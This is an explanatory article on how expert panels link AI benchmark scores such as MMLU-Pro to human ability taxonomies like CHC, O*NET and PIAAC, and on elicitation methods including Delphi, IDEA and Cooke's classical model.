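# Linking AI benchmarks to human abilities through expert panels

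## What does it mean to link a benchmark to a human ability?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Linking a benchmark to a human ability means judging which human capacities its tasks draw on, such as reading comprehension or arithmetic, and what level of those capacities a given score shows. The written record of these judgements is called a mapping. Making a mapping requires knowledge of both AI systems and how psychologists test people. Few people have both, so organisers tend to use an expert panel, which is a group of specialists whose judgements they collect and combine by a stated procedure.

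The fullest documented attempt to link AI benchmarks to human abilities is by the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA test of 15-year-old students. In 2016 it asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from a test for adults, and in June 2025 it published a set of AI Capability Indicators that rate AI on five-level scales. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, which introduced the indicators to a general audience, uses one score to illustrate the problem. OpenAI's o1 model scored 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, but few people outside a small technical circle can tell from that score which human abilities the model can replicate, or whether it is ready for use across the economy.

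### What a score of 0.893 contains

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects that range from physics to law. Most questions have ten answer options. Each question is an item, the smallest unit of a test that gets its own score. The testing company Vals AI reproduces one biology item in *MMLU Pro* (2026), where the model must choose which of eight specimens would most likely show mitotic cell division. The right answer is a lengthwise section of a shoot tip. The model writes out its reasoning and finishes with a letter, which a short program extracts and checks against the answer key. A score of 0.893 means that the model chose the right letter for about 89% of the questions.

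The score shows exactly how many answers were right, but it is harder to say what those answers have in common. Wang and colleagues examined 120 wrong answers from GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, and attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing subject knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. If wrong answers have such different causes, right answers presumably draw on a similar mix of strengths, which the score combines into one number. The score also averages over subjects, which hides differences between them. GPT-4o scored 72.6% overall, but 76.1% in mathematics and 51.0% in law.

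### Constructs, abilities and capabilities

Test designers use the word "construct" for the attribute that a test is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because a benchmark measures something abstract, which has no definite metric and can only be measured indirectly. Numeracy is a typical construct. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests it in people aged 16 to 65. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* gives the test's definition of numeracy as the ability to "access, use, interpret and communicate mathematical information and ideas" in the situations of adult life. Testers infer this ability from answers to 56 items.

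The inference works for people because their answers to part of a test are a fair guide to their answers on the rest. PIAAC sorts both questions and test-takers into levels. In literacy, an adult in the middle of Level 2 can answer about 92% of Level 1 questions, two-thirds of Level 2 questions and 26% of Level 3 questions. An ability, in this sense, is a fairly stable human capacity that affects performance on many tasks.

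A machine may not show this regularity. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* reports that specialists who advised the OECD warned that a system's success on one task does not imply an underlying ability that would bring success on others. The more cautious word "capability" therefore refers to what an AI system can do reliably, without assuming that it works as a human ability does. For example, "answers college-level biology questions in multiple-choice form" describes a capability, while "understands biology" credits the system with something closer to an ability. A mapping has to justify the step from the first to the second.

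*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, uses "reliability" to mean that results are replicable and consistent. Wang and colleagues tested one aspect of reliability by giving models the MMLU-Pro questions in 24 prompt styles. Scores varied by about 2%, compared with 4 to 5% on MMLU, the older benchmark that MMLU-Pro extends. Scores can also differ between testers. The OECD quotes 89.3% for o1, while Vals AI lists 83.49%. This gap of almost six points is larger than the variation from prompt wording in those trials, and its cause is unclear.

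Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of test scores. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is reliable, but its readings are not valid measures of weight. Because validity applies to an interpretation, the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. An MMLU-Pro score may be good evidence that a new model answers exam questions better than its predecessor did, but it is very weak evidence that the model could do a lawyer's work.

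### The chain from an item to a job

Using benchmark results to support a statement such as "AI can now do this part of a teacher's job" requires four inferences: from item scores to a benchmark score, from the benchmark score to a capability, from the capability to a human ability, and from the ability to a claim about school or work. Each inference involves expert judgement, but from different experts and to different degrees.

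A benchmark score depends on the answer key and on how the items are combined. Wang and colleagues had experts check their answer key, and in the questions taken from MMLU they found 350 incorrect answers and 1,953 correct options that had been treated as wrong. Vals AI averages the 14 subject scores, so a subject with few questions counts as much as one with many.

Researchers often do not examine the next inference, from a benchmark score to a capability. They tend to treat a good result on a mathematics benchmark as proof of general mathematical reasoning, a habit that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition.

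Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure what their labels claim, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models in much the same order, and they should agree more closely with each other than with a knowledge benchmark. Often they did not. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or score format agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same label. Part of the explanation may be that strong models tend to do well at everything, which would raise all the correlations together. Even so, a benchmark's label is weak evidence of which capability its scores reflect.

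Panels work mostly on the inference from a capability to a human ability. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of human testing to machine learning, doubts that anyone yet knows whether the "cognition" of a language model is comparable to human cognition. It also notes that any test may leave out part of the construct, a problem called construct underrepresentation, or give results that depend on something outside the construct. MMLU-Pro is an example of the first problem, since its reviewers removed proof problems because these do not fit a multiple-choice format. A panel that mapped the mathematics items to "mathematical ability" would have to remember that proof, a large part of mathematics, is missing.

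The last inference is from measured abilities to performance at work. Most tasks at work need several abilities at once. The OECD gives the example of a nurse moving a paralysed patient, and no language or reasoning score would show whether a machine could do that. Labour economists relate abilities to jobs with an exposure measure, an index of how closely AI capabilities match an occupation's requirements. The index does not forecast job losses. In presenting its own exposure measure, the OECD (2026) notes that actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice.

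### The bottles in the picture

One PIAAC question shows how the inference to a human ability can fail even when everyone scores the answer correctly. It shows a picture of packaged bottles and asks how many there are. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* reports that computer scientists who rated AI on the test's questions agreed that the numerical part was easy for a machine. Yet they gave AI its lowest rating on this question, because the packaging made many of the bottles unrecognisable to the machine vision of the time.

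The item is very easy for people. The OECD's *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* lists a numeracy item named "Bottles", very probably the same one, with a difficulty of 129 on a 500-point scale, the lowest of any numeracy item in the survey. The item remains confidential, but *IALS Sample Items*, a page of the US Institute of Education Sciences, gives a similar question from the pilot of an earlier adult survey: how many bottles are there in two full cases? The answer is 48.

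To see what went wrong, split the task in two. A correct answer requires recognising the bottles and then counting them, so the chance of success is roughly

P(correct) = P(recognises the bottles) × P(counts correctly, once recognised).

Nearly every adult recognises a bottle in a case, so for adults the first factor is close to 1. Any remaining differences between adults come from the second factor, so the item measures numeracy, as intended. For the machines that the experts had in mind, the second factor was close to 1 and the first was low, so their results depended on whether they recognised the bottles. For example, a hypothetical system that recognises the bottles 10% of the time and never miscounts would have the same 10% success rate as one that always recognises them but counts correctly 10% of the time, even though the first has the numeracy the item is meant to test and the second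 largely lacks it.

Recognising a wrapped bottle is a construct-irrelevant demand in this example, because the item requires it but it is not part of the construct. Tests for people contain many such demands, which do no harm there because test designers can rely on capacities that almost all people share. The OECD reports that the experts had also noted that human tests generally do not test what most people can do and machines cannot.

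Whether a demand is irrelevant, however, depends on what the construct is defined to include. PIAAC's numeracy framework expressly includes mathematical information in the form of objects and pictures, so one could argue that getting a number from a photograph is part of numeracy and that the low rating was fair. The OECD instead treated object recognition as an additional capability. The two positions can't be settled by examining the item, so someone has to choose a definition and write it down.

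As a remedy, some of the experts proposed listing the capabilities that each question needs and rating AI on each one separately. The OECD did not adopt this proposal because the experts would first have had to agree on a set of categories. Instead, it added an open question asking raters who doubted that AI could do the whole task to name the parts it could do. For the question about bottles, a rater could now write that AI could easily count the bottles but would have trouble seeing them.

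The low rating in the bottles example understated a capability, but a high score can also overstate one. Wang and colleagues suspected that models could use shortcuts in MMLU's four-option questions to pick the right letter without understanding why it was right. This was one reason they moved to ten options.

### Why organisers use panels

The obvious alternative, giving people and machines the same test and comparing the results, is unavailable for many human abilities because no such test exists. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* observes that language and vision have decades of benchmarks, while social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments, and that expert judgement has to fill the gaps. Existing human tests come with human results but may mislead when a machine takes them, as the bottles show. Existing AI benchmarks suit machines, but many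 lack a human baseline, which is the performance of a defined group of people on the same items.

The benchmarks also lack a common system that would allow a comparison with human skills. The OECD counted hundreds of them in 2023, varying in quality and purpose. Their results are hard for outsiders to interpret, and according to the OECD, even AI researchers do not know how a benchmark result relates to performance in real situations.

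Benchmarks also age quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that tests designed to challenge models for years stop being difficult within months. The top score on MMLU-Pro rose from GPT-4o's 72.6% in 2024 to 92.38% by September 2026, by which time Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models. Human abilities change far more slowly, which the OECD gives as a reason to use them as the fixed point of comparison. A scale of reading or reasoning can stay the same as tests are replaced, although experts must map each new test to it.

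The OECD worked with 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists on its indicators. This mix is useful because the work raises questions that need different expertise. In the case of the bottles, a computer scientist could say that machine vision fails when there is packaging in the way, but an assessment specialist is needed to judge whether seeing through packaging is part of numeracy.

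Such a group interprets existing evidence and runs no new tests, so the OECD classes expert judgements as indirect measures, which ultimately depend on direct tests of AI systems. If those tests are poor or missing, a panel can say so and offer an informed estimate, but it is still an estimate even if the panel agrees on it. Organisers may therefore add peer review by qualified people who did not produce the work. The OECD had 32 experts write the chapters of the technical volume behind the indicators and another 25 review them.

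## Which definitions of human ability can a panel use?

To record which abilities a benchmark draws on, panel members need a shared list of abilities and their definitions. Psychologists call such a list a taxonomy, and a panel can choose from several. These taxonomies are based on different evidence: test scores, the demands of jobs, the aims of education, or the words people use to describe personality. They therefore divide human performance differently, and the panel's choice affects what it concludes about a machine.

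### Abilities found in test scores

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model is a taxonomy of cognitive abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It grew out of Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Later researchers turned this pattern into a list of abilities using factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved variables, or factors (Kyllonen, *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, 2021).

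With a single factor, the score of person i on test j is

score(i, j) = λ(j) × F(i) + e(i, j).

Here F(i) is the person's level on the factor, and the loading λ(j) shows how strongly the test depends on it. The last term covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. When the tests in a group correlate more strongly than their loadings imply, the analyst adds a factor for the group and names it after what the tests seem to have in common.

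Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets from almost a century of research, and in 1993 he sorted the results into three levels, or strata. Narrow abilities such as induction are at the bottom, broad abilities are in the middle, and a general factor called g is at the top. Two other psychologists merged this scheme with Cattell and Horn's in 2001. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists the eight broad abilities that researchers usually include: comprehension-knowledge, fluid reasoning, working memory, learning efficiency, retrieval fluency, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Comprehension-knowledge, or crystallised intelligence, covers what a person has learned from education and culture.

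The CHC model is still changing, so a panel that uses it has to specify a version. Researchers used to treat learning efficiency and retrieval fluency as one broad ability, and the meta-analysis *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* puts the current number of broad abilities at 17.

Critics object that the list has grown too long for the evidence behind it. According to Kyllonen, g accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any test, which leaves less for the broad abilities to explain. The founders also disagreed about what g is. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* reports that Horn considered it a statistical abstraction. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological but conceded that it could be a "mathematical artifact". Wendy Johnson, who helped develop a rival model, complained more generally that factor analysis "spits back at us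 only what we put into it". Kyllonen still considers CHC a good enough basis, because the main models largely agree on the broad abilities. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors later based a definition of artificial general intelligence on CHC.

### Abilities found in jobs

Labour specialists start from the tasks people do at work. Dorsey and Oppler, of the US research organisation HumRRO, describe the usual procedure, called job analysis. An analyst lists a job's tasks and infers which knowledge, skills and abilities a worker needs for them. Test developers then write tests for those requirements.

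The US Department of Labor's O*NET database describes nearly 1,000 occupations in this way. Its list of 52 abilities builds on the work of the psychologist Edwin Fleishman and covers cognitive, psychomotor, physical and sensory abilities. For every occupation, eight analysts rate how important each ability is and what level the work requires. The cognitive abilities, such as inductive reasoning and number facility, resemble those in CHC, but the full list is wider. Carroll, for example, left psychomotor ability out of his survey. The list does not include emotional intelligence or collaboration, although O*NET's separate list of skills includes negotiation and persuasion.

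O*NET is useful to a panel mainly because it already rates occupations on skills and abilities. The OECD study *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* used O*NET to link jobs to AI experts' ratings of how far machines could take over about 100 skills and abilities.

### Definitions written for education and adult life

Expert groups define the constructs in PISA and PIAAC, drawing on the scientific literature and their own judgement. Greiff and Dörendahl, two psychologists who reviewed these tests for the OECD, divide the constructs into core domain skills, which follow school subjects, and transversal skills, such as collaboration and creative thinking, which apply across subjects. Mathematical literacy, for instance, is a core domain skill, defined as the capacity to "formulate, employ and interpret mathematics in a variety of contexts".

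These definitions reflect what societies want people to be able to do, so they change as priorities change. Ikeda (2024) lists the additional construct that PISA tests in each round, from creative problem solving in 2012 to media and AI literacy in 2029. PIAAC replaced "problem solving in technology-rich environments" with "adaptive problem solving" in its second cycle.

The questions also deliberately combine several abilities. In one PISA task, students work out how the three controls of an unfamiliar air conditioner affect temperature and humidity, then bring both to target values. This takes reading, reasoning and some systematic experimenting, so a machine's failure would be as ambiguous as it was with the bottles.

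### Social and emotional skills

Taxonomies of social and emotional skills are less settled. In *Understanding and testing social‑emotional skills*, De Fruyt mentions one collection of more than 160 terms. Some frameworks use the same name for different skills and others use different names for the same skill, which psychologists call the jingle-jangle fallacy. "Grit", for example, became popular in education as a name for perseverance towards long-term goals. Later studies found it was much the same as conscientiousness, a personality trait psychologists already knew, and added nothing to their predictions.

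De Fruyt and Oliver John grouped the skills into five domains: collaboration, engaging with others, emotion regulation, task performance and open-mindedness. Each corresponds to one of the Big Five personality traits, which psychologists derived by condensing hundreds of words for personality. A joint factor analysis of seven common questionnaires gives this some statistical support, since all their items fitted under the Big Five. The 2023 Survey of Adult Skills uses the same model for its social and emotional questions, according to the OECD's *What are social and emotional skills and why do they matter*.

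These taxonomies are awkward to apply to machines. In personality questionnaires, people report how they typically behave, whereas ability tests measure how well they can perform. A chatbot's rating of itself as calm is poor evidence of how it would deal with an angry customer. Kyllonen regards only performance tests as relevant to AI. In one such test, Hasad has always been able to figure out new appliances but cannot get his new phone to work, and the test-taker chooses whether he most likely feels distressed, confused, surprised, relieved or frustrated. Self-reports have limits for people too, and *Social and emotional skills* (Steponavičius, Gress-Wright and Linzarini, 2023) contributes to an OECD project that aims to supplement them with more direct assessments.

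### The 2021 debate

The chapters of the OECD's 2021 volume grew out of a workshop of psychologists and computer scientists in October 2020. In *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, Elliott recalls that the OECD's team had hoped to find one comprehensive taxonomy with suitable tests attached. The contributors disagreed about where to begin.

Kyllonen argued for a framework of human cognitive abilities because it gives a panel a basis for choosing what to test. A century of research shows which tests measure each broad ability reliably and how closely they correlate with it. He proposed using CHC's broad abilities and adding emotional intelligence and collaboration. He would give less weight to abilities such as processing speed, because the usual tests are easy, timed questions that would reveal little about a machine. He also cited O*NET to show that experts can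 rate jobs by such abilities, and suggested that they could rate machines the same way.

Dorsey and Oppler preferred to begin with occupations because, in their view, test results are valid only to the extent that they support conclusions about what people do at work. Questions on professional certification exams are close to the work, but rating AI on all of them would take too many judgements. One exam for human resources managers has 160 questions, so exams of that size for 1,000 occupations would require about 160,000 judgements, few of which would apply to any other occupation. Dorsey and Oppler therefore proposed taking one occupation from each of 16 career clusters, which reduces the number to 2,560. Experts would rate AI both on these questions and on O*NET's general descriptions. If the two sets of ratings led to the same conclusions, panels could use the general descriptions for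 all other occupations. This comparison would let researchers test part of the dispute, but they would still need to check the experts' ratings against what AI systems actually do.

Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, agreed with Kyllonen that abilities are a better basis than tasks, because success at one task is a poor predictor of success at another. For example, computers surpassed the best human chess players in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to reach human level at Go. But he argued that a taxonomy derived from people can treat two different abilities as one merely because they are correlated in humans. He and Karina Vold had therefore merged lists of abilities from psychology, animal cognition research and AI. They listed two abilities separately if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other.

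The result was a list of 14 abilities meant for both humans and machines:

- memory processes
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning and sequential decision-making
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modelling and social interaction
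- metacognition, which includes judging one's own chances of success

Each ability comes with a rubric for deciding whether a task requires it. This list has the advantage of not depending on how abilities happen to correlate in people, but it relies on its makers' judgement of what is conceivable and lacks the test data that support CHC. Google DeepMind has since published its own cognitive taxonomy.

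The computer scientist Ernest Davis was the most sceptical of the four about starting from human tests, and gave four reasons in the OECD's *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*. People and machines find different things difficult, so test designers' grading of questions by difficulty does not carry over to machines. Changes that a person would not notice can alter a machine's answer. Human tests leave out what their designers can take for granted, such as common sense. Machines can also make rare but bizarre errors that a controlled test may miss. Davis also doubted that abilities predict effects on work. For example, word processors largely replaced typists although they could not feed paper, and the tests used to compare typists are irrelevant to them. He thought the most reliable test was of a well-defined task in a particular workplace.

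Some of the evidence in these chapters is now out of date. Davis noted that in May 2020 Google search could name the largest US state and give the population of Alaska, but could not give the population of the largest state. Current language models can easily answer that last question. One objection Hernández-Orallo raised to human tests was that different AI systems usually passed different tests. This matters less now that a single model can take many of them. His objection that a test calibrated on people may measure something else in machines still applies, as do Davis's first and third reasons, because they concern how people design tests.

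Elliott concluded that the project should combine approaches based on human taxonomies, on complex tasks from education and work, and on "missing AI capabilities", which people have but tests for adults rarely cover. For language, this might mean a vocabulary test, a test of pronoun reference designed for machines, a PISA reading task and a practical exam lasting several hours for manufacturing technicians. The OECD eventually wrote nine scales of its own.

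### Why common abilities go missing

Human taxonomies omit some basic abilities because of the way psychologists construct them. Factor analysis works on differences between people. In the single-factor formula above, two tests j and k vary together by

Cov(j, k) = λ(j) × λ(k) × Var(F),

where Var(F) measures how much people differ on the factor. Nearly all adults recognise everyday objects equally well, so for object recognition Var(F) is close to zero. The covariance is then close to zero too, no matter how heavily both tests depend on recognising objects. The analysis finds no such factor, even though every test-taker used the ability.

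The OECD's volume also gives understanding basic language and finding one's way through a complex physical environment as examples of such skills. Taxonomies of these skills exist in research on animals, child development and brain disorders, where differences in them are larger. Job analysis can leave similar gaps. Dorsey and Oppler noted that O*NET does not include activities of daily living, such as dressing and shopping for groceries, and suggested adding them.

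Correlations among people can also group together abilities that machines have separately. Carroll's model has one broad factor for both retrieving knowledge and producing ideas, which critics consider quite different functions. A conventional web search engine retrieves far more than any person could but produces no ideas, so a single rating on that factor would not describe it well.

Memory is an example of how this affects a panel's choices. Kyllonen suggested leaving general memory out of an AI assessment, partly because researchers had not shown that it relates to educational outcomes the way fluid and crystallised abilities do. Hernández-Orallo included memory and defined it to cover memory of past episodes. Elliott, summarising another chapter, lists knowledge of one's personal experience among the things AI systems of the time lacked. Even if memory explains few of the differences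 between students, a lack of it could still limit a machine.

### One bar chart under three taxonomies

The effect of choosing a taxonomy is easiest to see with a single question. *Communicating population health statistics through graphs*, a randomised trial of graph designs, included a clustered bar chart. One task was to pick the category with the lowest value at a given point on the horizontal axis. Of the 187 people who saw the unaltered graphs, 94% succeeded. They had to understand the question, find the right cluster, tell the bars apart and compare their heights. *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics* similarly separates the perceptual stage of reading a graph from the later steps, relating positions to numbers and working out what they mean.

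The table gives one plausible classification of the task. It also shows what each taxonomy would imply about a hypothetical system that compares numbers perfectly in a typed table but cannot tell bars apart in an image.

| Taxonomy | Abilities the question draws on | What the system's failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| CHC | Fluid reasoning or quantitative knowledge, perhaps visual processing | Weak quantitative ability, unless the panel included visual processing |
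| PIAAC | Numeracy | Low numeracy |
| Hernández-Orallo's list | Visual processing, attention and search, comprehension, quantitative reasoning | A possible weakness in any of the four, which separate tests could trace to vision |

The CHC entry is the hardest to decide. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists quantitative reasoning under fluid reasoning but mathematical knowledge under a separate broad ability, so a panel must first decide which of the two people use to compare bars. Visual processing is also hard to judge, because typical CHC tests of it ask people to fold paper in their minds or picture a painted block cut into cubes, while reading a bar chart relies on something more basic. Peebles and Ali explain in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* that people automatically group bars that are close together or share a colour, which leads them to the right labels.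 Non-experts did significantly worse with equivalent line graphs. This grouping helps people, but when 94% of them answer correctly, a factor analysis has few differences to detect.

A small change to the question can also change its CHC classification. Another question in the same trial required knowledge of an acronym, and only 13% of people answered it correctly. The differences between people presumably came mostly from what they knew, so a panel using CHC would add comprehension-knowledge to the abilities the question requires. A panel using PIAAC's definition of numeracy would more likely treat knowing the acronym as irrelevant to the ability being measured.

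The most useful classification depends on what the panel's audience wants to know. A report that the hypothetical system has low numeracy would mislead an employer that keeps all its figures in spreadsheets, but would be about right for one whose staff spend their days reading printed charts.

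## Who sits on a panel, and how are their judgements collected?

The panel's members have to judge what a particular test question requires and whether a machine could answer it, because a list of abilities does not show either. Each profession contributes something different. In a made-up numeracy question, a news item reports that a town had 240 burglaries last year and that the number has since increased by half. The test-taker picks this year's figure from four options: 120, 290, 360 and 480.

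An assessment specialist knows what the question demands and how the scoring works, including that a blind guess has a one-in-four chance of being right and that people who read "by half" as "by 50" will tend to choose 290. A psychologist can judge which construct the answer reflects, such as reading comprehension or reasoning about proportions, and what else a person who gets it right can usually do. A labour economist knows which occupations involve this kind of calculation, and at what level. An AI researcher knows whether current systems can answer such questions and whether they might succeed by a shortcut, for example because a near-copy of the question was in the training data.

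AI research is too broad for one person to follow. Baret, Révai and colleagues, in the methods chapter of the OECD's 2023 volume, point out that a specialist in language processing may not know of recent advances in computer vision, and so may rate AI too low on questions with pictures. Many questions combine pictures and text, so organisers cannot simply send each question to the right specialist. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend mixed panels so that the members' combined knowledge covers the whole problem. They also report that expertise is more useful for judging how things stand now than for predicting change, which favours panels that rate current AI systems over panels that forecast future ones.

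Knowing a subject is different from being able to express that knowledge in numbers. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density. They found no clear difference in performance attributable to participants' professional or demographic backgrounds. Reputation and experience may therefore be poor guides to who will rate most accurately, which makes the procedure for collecting ratings more important.

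### Separate answers, equal or unequal weights

Baret and colleagues compare six protocols, which differ mainly in how much the experts interact. They range from mathematical aggregation, where organisers calculate a group answer from individual ones, to behavioural aggregation, where the experts talk until they agree.

The simplest protocol is a one-shot survey. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, and the organisers usually average the answers with equal weight. Nobody can dominate the group or feel pressure to conform, and averaging partly cancels out random errors. However, misunderstandings go uncorrected, and an expert who knows of a relevant AI system has no way to tell the others.

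Even when all experts' answers count equally, the result depends on how organisers combine them. Suppose five of nine experts are certain that AI can answer a question and four are certain that it cannot. Under a majority rule, the question counts as one AI can answer, while averaging the answers gives 56% confidence that it can. The OECD used the majority rule for its PIAAC studies and the average for PISA.

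Cooke's classical method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, also keeps the experts apart, but it gives more weight to those who do well on a test. The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the usual procedure. For each seed question, the expert names three values, which the true value should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. For N seed questions, the organisers calculate

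T = 2N × Σ s(k) × ln(s(k) / p(k)),

where p(k) is the share of true values that should fall in range k, s(k) is the share that did, and the sum runs over the four ranges. The calibration score C is the probability that an expert with perfectly judged ranges would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's weight is proportional to C × I, where I is an information score that is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert whose C is below a cut-off gets no weight.

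With 20 seed questions, for example, the true values should fall into the four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, and an expert with this result gets a C of 1. An overconfident expert makes the middle two ranges too narrow, so more true values fall into the outer two. A result of 3, 7, 7 and 3 gives a C of about 0.10, and a result of 5, 5, 5 and 5 gives about 0.00014. The method therefore penalises overconfidence severely, whereas an equally weighted average counts an overconfident expert as much as anyone else.

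It is less clear whether these weights make the group's answer more accurate. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Goossens in which the classical method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But they scored the results with the method's own formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights, which gave the method an advantage. Hemming and colleagues cite a later review of 73 studies that also favoured performance weights.

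*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection from Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who later co-wrote the OECD chapter. They argued that ten seed questions are too few to test whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Calleo adds that seed questions are often related, so one surprise can make an expert wrong on several. In his simulations, the classical score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three social science studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. An AI panel would probably have the same problem, because one strong new model can raise the scores on many benchmarks.

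The case for weighting experts is strongest when they differ greatly in quality. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested this with language models as the experts. Equal weighting was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when some were unreliable. Organisers who screen their panellists carefully may therefore gain little from weighting them.

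Rowe and Wright recommend equal weights because organisers rarely have enough data to rank the experts. When organisers have good records of past results, they could often use those data directly instead of asking a panel. Findings are mixed on whether self-rated expertise predicts accuracy, so it is not a dependable substitute for performance data. Baret and colleagues add that testing experts may alienate them. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), which applied Cooke's method, kept the experts' weights anonymous. For AI panels, equal weights seem the better default until someone can write enough independent seed questions.

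### Do repeated rounds help?

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from each other without meeting. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The organisers take the mean or median of the final round as the group's judgement. Because the answers are anonymous, a senior or forceful member has less influence, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

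Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with a simple average of separate estimates, often the panel's own first-round average. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. These counts overstate the support for Delphi, because only five of the 12 studies reported significant improvements, and two of those five may have used the same data. The other seven found smaller or conditional gains. Delphi did better than ordinary group meetings in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties.

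In many of these experiments, students answered questions such as "What is the diameter of Jupiter?" People who know nothing about a subject have little to teach each other, so the experiments may understate what experts would gain. In a 1971 study, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields but less accurate on other questions.

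The kind of feedback also matters. Rowe and Wright ran an experiment in which some participants saw the group's average, some saw the other members' reasons, and some got no feedback. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They changed their answers less often than the other participants, but their changes tended to be in the right direction. An average alone shows people what the group thinks but not why, which can bring back the conformity that Delphi is supposed to prevent.

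Panellists' answers usually converge over the rounds, so agreement at the end does not prove that the answers are accurate. Baret and colleagues describe Delphi as a process that continues until the experts agree. Rowe and Wright instead recommend stopping when the answers are stable, usually after three rounds, even if they still differ. They consider it a mistake to add rounds to force agreement between people who have good reasons to disagree. More rounds also cause more panellists to drop out.

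### Protocols that include discussion

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Experts study the questions and make private estimates, discuss the results as a group, and then make a second set of private estimates, which the organisers combine mathematically. The experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and they do not have to agree. In the version that Baret and colleagues describe, experts also answer seed questions, and their answers determine their weights.

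To reduce overconfidence, IDEA asks for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The organisers then stretch or shrink each range to a common confidence level, often 80%. For a best estimate b, a lowest value l and a confidence of c per cent, the new lower limit is

b − (b − l) × 80 / c.

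Suppose an expert thinks AI could answer 60% of a test's questions, with a plausible range of 50 to 70% and 50% confidence in that range. The adjusted range is 44 to 76%. The expert sees this range before the second round and can change it.

In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned participants to eight groups and averaged the estimates in each group without weighting them by performance. The group estimates were almost always better than individual estimates, and the second round improved both. Two questions were ambiguous, which had apparently caused much of the variation in the first answers, so the facilitator clarified them before the discussion. Ambiguity has also affected AI panels. The OECD found that some of its experts were rating systems built for one type of question, while others had in mind a single system that could handle the whole test.

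Researchers have used IDEA to interpret AI benchmarks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical language model could solve. They then estimated the probability that a cybercrime group would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating this with harder tasks linked levels of benchmark performance to levels of risk. But the method takes a lot of work. One risk model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons.

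The nominal group technique follows similar steps, but the experts meet face to face. They make private, anonymous estimates before and after the discussion, and the final estimates count equally. Experts can explain more in conversation than in a written summary, but the most eloquent members can have too much influence. Rowe and Wright found that neither this technique nor Delphi was clearly better. Two studies favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference. Delphi is cheaper because nobody has to travel.

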